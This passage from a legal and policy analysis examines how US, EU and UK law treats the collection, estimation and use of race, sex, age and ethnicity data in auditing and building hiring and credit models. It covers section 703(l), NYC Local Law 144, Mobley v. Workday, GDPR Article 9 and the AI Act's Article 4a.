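It is harder to tell whether section 703(l) forbids training penalties. One argument is that there is no result to alter, because a penalty of the kind Rottman and colleagues tested acts before any applicant has a score, and the finished formula treats everyone's answers alike. The opposing argument is that the penalty exists to change results by race, and that Congress can't have meant to forbid giving applicants five extra points because of their race while allowing a vendor to hide those points in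 the model's weights. The critique by Lipton and colleagues strengthens the opposing argument, because a flexible model can come close to reproducing separate cut-offs for each group. No court appears to have applied section 703(l) to a model trained with such a penalty.

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2020) studied what 18 vendors of hiring assessments had disclosed about their methods. They point out that techniques for reducing a disparity automate the search for a less discriminatory alternative, which Title VII already gives employers a reason to carry out. They were less convinced by the vendors' evidence. An assessment that passes the four-fifths rule on one set of people may fail it on another, so an employer can learn little about its own applicants from a vendor's general assurance.

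Choosing between finished models is easier to defend, and there is a loose precedent for it. In 1994, Nassau County, New York, gave a 25-part police exam to more than 25,000 people. Its advisers then looked for a combination of parts that predicted performance with less adverse impact, and the county scored only nine of the parts. Rejected candidates sued, and in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for the county. It held that wanting to reduce the harm an exam does to minority candidates is not the same as wanting to discriminate against others, and that the county had not violated section 703(l) because it scored every candidate the same way.

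The county's choice looks much like choosing Model 3 over Model 1. But the county chose after people had taken the exam, which *Ricci* later made much riskier. Gottfredson (1996) argued in *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests to Satisfy the U.S. Justice Department* that the county got its result by removing most of what measured reasoning ability, at the expense of good policing. An employer in the same position would need strong evidence that the alternative predicts performance equally well.

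The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now goes further and, like Justice Scalia in *Ricci*, regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view is hard to reconcile with the rest of its opinion, which accepts that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination. Employers are probably safest choosing among alternatives before launch and recording the evidence on both performance and impact.

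On June 29 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

### The pymetrics audit

The hiring vendor pymetrics, a New York start-up, let outsiders inspect how it chose its models. People applying for jobs with its clients played short computer games that measured traits such as attention and appetite for risk. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its audit.

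The client picked employees who did the job well, and these employees played the games. The company fitted a model to tell them from a wider pool of players. It then ran the model on a separate set of people who had volunteered their race and sex, and compared the groups' pass rates. If a ratio between these rates fell below 0.80, the company changed the model and tested again. The company gave the client only a model that had passed, and that model took no group label as an input.

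This goes beyond an audit because each failure influenced the next attempt, so group data shaped the final formula. It does not violate the plain text of section 703(l), since every applicant faces the same formula and cut-off. But repeated selection may have made the ratios look better than they would be among real applicants.

Researchers at Northeastern University had access to the company's code and data. They checked whether the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether race or sex could reach the scoring model. They also looked for ways an employee could bypass the test, by accident or on purpose, and examined the company's assumptions about people who had not given their race or sex. The software passed, though the researchers had some reservations and suggestions.

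The auditors did not test whether the games identify good employees, so the audit covered the first step of a disparate impact case but not the second. A tool that passed people at random would also have satisfied the four-fifths rule, given enough applicants. Pymetrics paid the university for the audit, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper. Nothing suggests the payment changed the findings, since most of the questions were about whether the code met a definite requirement. The company had more influence over which questions the auditors asked.

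### New York City's audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not cover age or disability. The auditor may exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate. If the employer has too little historical data of its own, it can rely on data from other employers that use the tool, or on test data if the summary explains why.

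Missing data on sex and race is the audit's weak point. The auditor reports how many people's sex or race is unknown, then calculates the ratios without them. The city's guidance does not let the auditor estimate the missing data, so the auditor can't use BISG, the standard method in lending. This avoids errors from estimating race but leaves errors from non-response, whose size can't be judged from the summary's count of unknowns.

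The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 may keep using it after publishing the figure. But publication gives any rejected applicant the first piece of evidence for a Title VII claim, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks a civil penalty of at most $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Some firms may well find it cheaper not to publish.

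For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that description, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit report is exempt or breaking the law.

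The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which was unlikely to work because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

An employer that publishes a poor ratio still has to find out what caused it. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes changing each candidate's protected traits and their proxies to those of the favoured group, rescoring the candidate, and flagging decisions that change. On census income data, a reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% if the reviewer had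 chosen decisions by group alone.

The test was fairly easy, since the method detects only the influence of variables that someone has already labelled as proxies. Correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the ratio up to 0.80, because qualifications such as education were also related to group membership. Employers should be careful about making such corrections. Rescoring everyone under a revised formula is a change of model, but raising the scores of only the flagged candidates in group B is very close to what section 703(l) prohibits.

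### California, Illinois and Colorado

State duties now matter more to many employers than federal enforcement does. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring, in effect since October 1, 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to software that screens or ranks applicants. Employers must keep the related data for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but a court may consider whether the employer ran one, how good it was and what the employer did about the result. This gives employers a strong incentive to test and an even stronger one to act on the findings. California also requires private employers with at least 100 employees to report pay by race, ethnicity and sex, so collection there would continue even if the federal form ended. From January 1, 2027, separate state privacy rules require covered businesses that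 use automated technology to make hiring decisions to give notice and, with exceptions, allow people to opt out.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. An employer that ranks applicants by the length of their commute could face a dispute over whether it has broken the zip code rule.

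An older Illinois law is one of the few anywhere that directly tie the use of a model to the collection of group data. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who advance and those who don't, and report the data to the state every year.

As of December 2026, Colorado has no law in force specifically on AI in hiring. The state repealed its 2024 act weeks before the postponed start date of June 30, and its ordinary discrimination law applies until the replacement takes effect in January. In Connecticut, a law effective October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

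### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without success and sued the company in 2023. Workday replied that it doesn't employ these applicants or reject anyone. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent by doing part of their screening. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim, and more than 15,000 have. A 2026 ruling kept claims under California law in the case because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

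The dispute is now over whether applicants can sue as a group. They want to represent classes based on race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of people. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that each customer enables and configures the features differently. It adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

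That last comparison proves little, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. It doesn't show whether older applicants were rejected or ignored more often than younger ones where the software was switched on, and nobody in the case can tell yet. Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages, so the applicants' own expert did not analyse age. The 15,000 know their own ages, but a selection rate for older applicants is only informative when compared with one for younger applicants, who have no reason to join. The applicants' lawyers could try to estimate age from graduation years on CVs, but those estimates would have the same kind of errors as estimates of race.

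A disparity is harder to prove against a vendor that holds no group data, at least for a while. But lacking the data did not keep Workday out of court, and it leaves a vendor unable to show that its software has no disparity or to look for a better model. The vendor's customers often have applicants' race and sex from application forms, so a court could order them to produce the records, and the vendor might first see its own impact ratio in an opponent's expert report. A vendor would do better to collect this information from its customers for testing and keep it out of the scoring system.

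The age claim also has an advantage for the applicants because the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded that statute from its opinion. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. A ruling for Workday would not decide whether the software discriminates, but it could force the applicants to sue individually, which few could afford.

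### Each use of the attribute in hiring

| Use of the attribute | Present position for employers and vendors | Main condition or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asking applicants for race or sex | Generally allowed, and the Uniform Guidelines expect records by group | Answers should be voluntary and hidden from decision-makers; the EEOC plans to drop the record-keeping duties |
| Estimating race or sex for an audit | Title VII does not expressly forbid it | New York City does not accept estimates in its compulsory audits |
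| Auditing outcomes by group | Lawful, and compulsory for covered tools in New York City | No special privilege protects the results |
| Choosing between attribute-blind models by group outcomes | Fairly strong position before launch | The Justice Department regards a purpose of altering racial balance as discrimination |
| Using race or sex in training only | Unsettled | A court might treat it as altering test results under section 703(l) |
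| Using race or sex in scoring, including separate cut-offs | Section 703(l) forbids it for employment tests | Good intentions and greater accuracy are no defence |
| Favouring older applicants in scoring | Federal age law does not forbid it | Some states also protect younger workers |
| Using a proxy in order to exclude a group | Disparate treatment | Illinois also bans zip codes as a proxy |

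## What European and UK law allows

A European lender must first establish that it may hold group labels at all, whereas a US lender that holds them worries mainly about how it may use them. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits firms from processing special category data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. "Processing" means almost anything a firm can do with data, so the prohibition covers asking for an applicant's ethnicity, estimating it, storing it and counting approvals by ethnicity.

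Sex and age are not on the Article 9 list. A lender still needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR to record them, and may collect no more than its purpose requires, but it does not have to find an exception to a prohibition. An audit by sex is therefore much easier to justify than one by ethnicity. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds, and four of these are also special category data, as van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*:

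| Ground | Special category data? | Do the directives cover hiring? | Do they cover credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes, usually as health data | Yes | No |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |

National laws often fill the gaps in the last column.

### Estimated traits

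A US card issuer that can't ask about race can estimate it with BISG. A European lender can't avoid Article 9 this way, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal the trait only indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the name of an official's partner counted because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, although customers might have bought them for someone else. An estimate therefore doesn't have to be certain to qualify, and a 0.63 probability that a named applicant belongs to an ethnic group is probably special category data.

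Applied without limit, this reasoning would make every surname and postcode special category data, and the court has not said exactly where the limit is. It seems sensible to distinguish a lender that keeps postcodes to send letters from one that uses them to work out who belongs to which group. Many European lenders couldn't run BISG anyway, because France and Germany don't ask about race in their censuses and so have no official table of surnames by race.

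The EU's AI Act bans systems that categorise individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The ban does not mention sex or age. Rottman and colleagues obtained their race labels partly from a still image of each applicant. A European hiring vendor that did the same would have to rely on an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

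### How Article 4a came about

Before the AI Act, the most obvious exception for an audit was the applicant's explicit consent. Consent has to be free, but someone who needs a loan or a job may not feel free to refuse. Most other exceptions that might apply require a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in the EU that allowed firms to use special category data to correct bias in AI.

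The AI Act created such a law in 2024. Its Article 10(5) let the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the firm that develops it, use special category data to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. Dating apps are not, so Article 10(5) would not have let the Dutch app Breeze process users' ethnicity to prevent discrimination, even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in 2023 that Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to do so.

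*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a on July 27, 2026. Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers (the firms that use those systems) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, but one that buys a score from a vendor is normally only a deployer, so Article 10(5) gave it no permission to test the score by ethnicity.

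Article 4a does not require the wider group to look for bias, but Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take appropriate measures against it. For credit and hiring systems, this duty starts on December 2, 2027, but providers can use the Article 4a permission now to prepare. A system already on the market by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a refit counts as such a change, a lender that refits its model every year would lose the exemption at its first refit after that date.

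### The safeguards, applied to the lender

Anyone relying on Article 4a must show that processing the data is "strictly necessary". Under the Court of Justice's case law, a measure is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would work about as well. Van Bekkum adds that "strict" necessity requires a precisely defined purpose. "Checking our model for fairness" would probably be too vague, and a much better purpose would be "measuring whether approval rates differ between these ethnic groups, and choosing a model with a smaller gap".

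Suppose the lender with 10,000 applications is Dutch, and A and B are ethnic groups. Article 4a sets six conditions:

| Condition | What the lender has to do |
|---|---|
| Other data would not work | Rule out synthetic and anonymised data first |
| Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | Replace names with random codes and keep the labels out of marketing and scoring |
| Controlled access | Let only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality open the attribute table, and log each visit |
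| No access for other parties | Keep the labels away from vendors, researchers and other lenders |
| Deletion | Delete the labels once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
| Written reasons | Record why it needed ethnic data and why other data would not do |

A separate attribute table with a pseudonymous key meets most of the technical conditions. The first condition is harder to meet. The lender can't generate realistic synthetic records of ethnicity without a real sample, and synthetic records wouldn't show how its model treated real people. But if the national statistics office could match the lender's decisions to its own records and return only group totals, the lender would struggle to justify needing individual labels.

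The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. Van Bekkum reads it as allowing a firm to receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, but not to set up a platform for sharing sensitive data. It is less clear whether an auditor who works on the lender's instructions counts as another party. The lender can avoid the question by bringing in the auditor to supervise the lender's own staff, or by releasing only group totals.

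Strict necessity also limits how many people the lender may ask. A random sample of 2,000 would be enough to show that the impact ratio is below 0.80, so the lender would need a good reason to ask all 10,000. Studying a smaller group or doing a more detailed analysis could be a good reason.

Finally, the lender needs an ordinary legal basis as well as the exception. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems. That basis does not help a deployer with no duty to test, and it is doubtful for a provider whose duty has not yet begun. The most likely alternative is the firm's "legitimate interest", under which people have a right to object. If many applicants in B objected, the sample could become as misleading as if they had left the question blank.

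### How far correction reaches

Article 4a covers both detection and correction, so a firm may act on what it finds. Because the text joins the two with "and", a lender that measured ethnic disparities every year with no intention of correcting them could find its processing harder to defend. The US position is almost the reverse, since measuring is the safest use there and acting on the result creates the risk.

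Choosing between attribute-blind models fits the permission well, because the lender can compare Model 1 and Model 3 on a modest sample and neither model needs anyone's ethnicity to run. Reweighing also fits, since it corrects the training data. It is less clear whether constrained training does. Under the old text, van Bekkum thought a provider could use sensitive data only to examine and correct its datasets, not to look for bias that came from the model. The part of Article 4a on high-risk providers still refers to the same duty about datasets, while the part on deployers and other systems refers to harmful biases in general. On that reading, a lender might have more freedom as the deployer of its model than as its provider, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

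Strict necessity is the bigger obstacle to constrained training. If the lender fits its model on 60% of its records, it needs 6,000 labels to constrain the fitting but only 2,000 for a useful comparison of finished models. To justify constrained training, the lender would have to show that comparing finished models could not reduce the disparity enough.

The law leaves little room for separate cut-offs by ethnicity. The lender would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, so it could never finish the correction and delete the data. The GDPR also restricts the use of special category data in fully automated decisions with significant effects, such as refusing a loan.

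### Whether deletion allows monitoring

Suppose the lender switches to Model 3 in January, deletes the labels and refits the model in June. To audit the refitted model, the lender has to collect new labels and again justify doing so.

Article 4a does not define when a firm has "corrected" a bias. A ratio of 0.80 on the data used to choose Model 3 is weak evidence that the bias is corrected, so the lender could reasonably argue for keeping the labels until it has tested the model on new applicants, but not for keeping them indefinitely in case the problem returns. Oddly, a lender that finds and corrects a bias must delete its labels sooner than one that finds no bias, which has nothing to correct and may keep its labels until the retention period ends.

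Van Bekkum argues that lawmakers deliberately left the word "monitoring" out of Article 10(5) to prevent firms from processing sensitive data continuously. The word is still missing, but the case for checks after development is now stronger, because Article 4a covers deployers, who use systems that have already been developed, and mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. A credit model is one such system, since the lender learns about repayment only from the people it approved. An annual audit with a new sample, a fixed purpose and a deletion date therefore seems defensible, but a permanent database of people's ethnicity does not.

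The lender can keep totals such as "840 of 2,000 approved", which identify nobody, and use them to track the ratio over the years. The GDPR has a separate exception for legal claims, which might justify keeping some labels longer if a rejected applicant sues.

### The argument over the extension

Lawmakers gave two reasons for extending the permission. A deployer can cause bias through the way it uses a system, even if the provider tested it carefully, and harmful bias also occurs in systems outside the high-risk list. The regulation's preamble cites tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. A more concrete example is Breeze, which had been told to fix a problem it had no clear permission to measure.

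The data protection authorities agreed in principle. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that uncorrected bias may endanger more people than testing for it does. But they objected to the European Commission's draft, which replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. They wanted to restore the old standard and limit the permission for other systems to sufficiently serious risks.

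The Council and the European Parliament restored the strict necessity requirement, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They did not separately require the bias to be serious, but it must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Unequal loan approval rates would easily meet this condition, while slightly worse music recommendations probably would not.

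Disability groups remain opposed. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) objects that firms can use people's sensitive data without their consent and will largely decide when this is necessary. It fears "unpaid data extraction". For example, a company might improve its speech recognition with recordings of people who have atypical speech, without paying them or giving them any control. The EDF also reports that Europe's networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions warned against normalising large-scale collection of sensitive data.

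In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations doubt that pseudonymisation protects detailed records, because advanced AI tools can increasingly identify the people in them. They also point out that most of the Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk list, which makes misuse harder for regulators to detect.

The most serious complaint is that firms judge necessity for themselves. No authority has to approve a firm's reasons in advance, and a regulator may never read them. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities can investigate, so low-risk systems are still subject to supervision, but an authority has to know which systems to examine. The objection about consent is weaker for an audit, because a sample limited to applicants who consent can hide the disparity. A firm can reduce the conflict by telling applicants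 about the test, asking only a small sample for their data and honouring objections.

Forthcoming joint guidelines from the European Data Protection Board and the Commission could settle some of these questions. A Board official told a 2026 conference that they would cover bias detection, and the final version could arrive by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. A separate reform of the GDPR is under way. The member states' governments announced their position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would confirm that firms can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. EDRi warns that the reform could also create further exceptions for special category data in AI development. Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

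### What equality law adds

Article 4a settles only whether a firm may process the data. A lender could meet all six conditions and still discriminate.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A good motive is no defence, and accuracy can be a defence only for age discrimination and in a few narrow exceptions. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had directly discriminated against a man by refusing him credit for an online purchase. The company had based its score on real repayment statistics, but the score used sex, age, first language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice similarly struck down an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to set different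 prices for men and women. The women in Andreeva and Matuszyk's study who lost loans under the blind model would have had no right to a model that used their sex.

Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact but places more of the burden of proof on the firm. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest a neutral practice puts her group at a particular disadvantage, the firm must show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The claimant doesn't have to identify a less discriminatory alternative. A lender that could have had Model 3 at no cost will struggle to show that Model 1 is necessary, so it has a stronger legal reason than a US lender to compare models by group outcomes. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a complete refusal to disclose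 information could count against the employer.

The Court of Justice has not settled whether using a protected attribute in training is direct discrimination. The closest case is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most people there, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain. By the same reasoning, a lender that penalised a postcode because of its residents' ethnic origin would be discriminating directly.

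An applicant in group A could try to use *CHEZ* to challenge constrained training, since the lender changed the weight on her postcode for reasons related to ethnicity. The lender could answer that it was removing an unjustified disadvantage, which the law on indirect discrimination encourages it to do. This answer is good if the old weight exaggerated the risk in that postcode, but much weaker if the new weight makes the predictions worse just to reach a target.

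The lender might also call the adjustment positive action, a measure to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. EU law lets member states allow such measures but does not give private firms a general right to adopt them, so the lender needs a basis in national law. The main cases concern women in public employment. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. Cut-offs of 620 points for A and 600 for B look much more like the Swedish rule than the preference in *Marschall*.

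### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since November 20, 2026, member states have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It bars lenders from using special category data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, even if the data would improve the prediction. The conditions for getting credit also may not discriminate on any ground in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, disability and religion, though lenders may offer different conditions for objective reasons.

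The ban applies to the information a lender uses to assess a consumer, so it should not prevent an audit of past decisions. It also doesn't clearly prevent the lender from using past applicants' ethnicity to choose or train a model, since the finished model assesses new applicants without it. A claimant could reply that the ethnicity data still shaped the assessment, much as a US claimant might argue about a "system" of evaluation. This particular ban doesn't cover sex or age.

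A less noticed part of the Directive may do more to restrict proxies. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and they may not draw on social networks. A first name or browsing history is hard to describe as a financial circumstance, though postcode is less clear. If a lender uses automated processing, the consumer can also ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

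### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, including the restriction on special category data, but it is outside the AI Act. Since 2018, a condition in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act has let British firms process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary for "identifying or keeping under review" whether groups enjoy equal opportunity or treatment. The condition covers continuing monitoring, while it is unclear whether Article 4a does. It does not require firms to delete the data once they have corrected a bias, though the GDPR's general limits on storage still apply.

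Under this condition, a firm needs a written policy, must stop if a person objects in writing, and may not process the data to take decisions about a particular individual. It can therefore audit its model and use the result to choose a better one, but it can't rely on the condition to give an applicant a different cut-off. It is not settled whether the condition covers using the data in training. A firm could argue that it is promoting equality and not deciding about anyone in the training data.

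The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives a hiring example in its guidance on AI. An employer wants to test whether CV-scoring software disadvantages people of some faiths, so it asks a sample of applicants about their religion, relying on the equality-monitoring condition. The regulator put this guidance under review after Parliament amended data protection law in 2025. It is much more wary of estimating such characteristics than of asking about them. When it audited recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some estimated candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and criticised this as too inaccurate for monitoring bias and often unlawful.

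The Equality Act 2010 covers hiring and credit, and largely follows the European distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. This reasoning should help someone challenging a complex model, though the employer can still try to justify the disparity.

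Under the Act's positive action rules, an employer may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented or disadvantaged group only if she is as well qualified as her rival, and may not do so as a general policy. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed an interview stage as equally qualified, then favoured those from underrepresented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had done well at the interview. An employer that treated everyone above a model's cut-off as equally qualified, and then chose by group, would face the same objection.

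Lenders have to rely on a more general provision, which allows proportionate steps to overcome a group's disadvantage. Advertising to group B would be easier to defend under this provision than setting a lower cut-off for the group. Age is again an exception, because a UK lender may use it to assess risk if the information is relevant and comes from a source it is reasonable to rely on.
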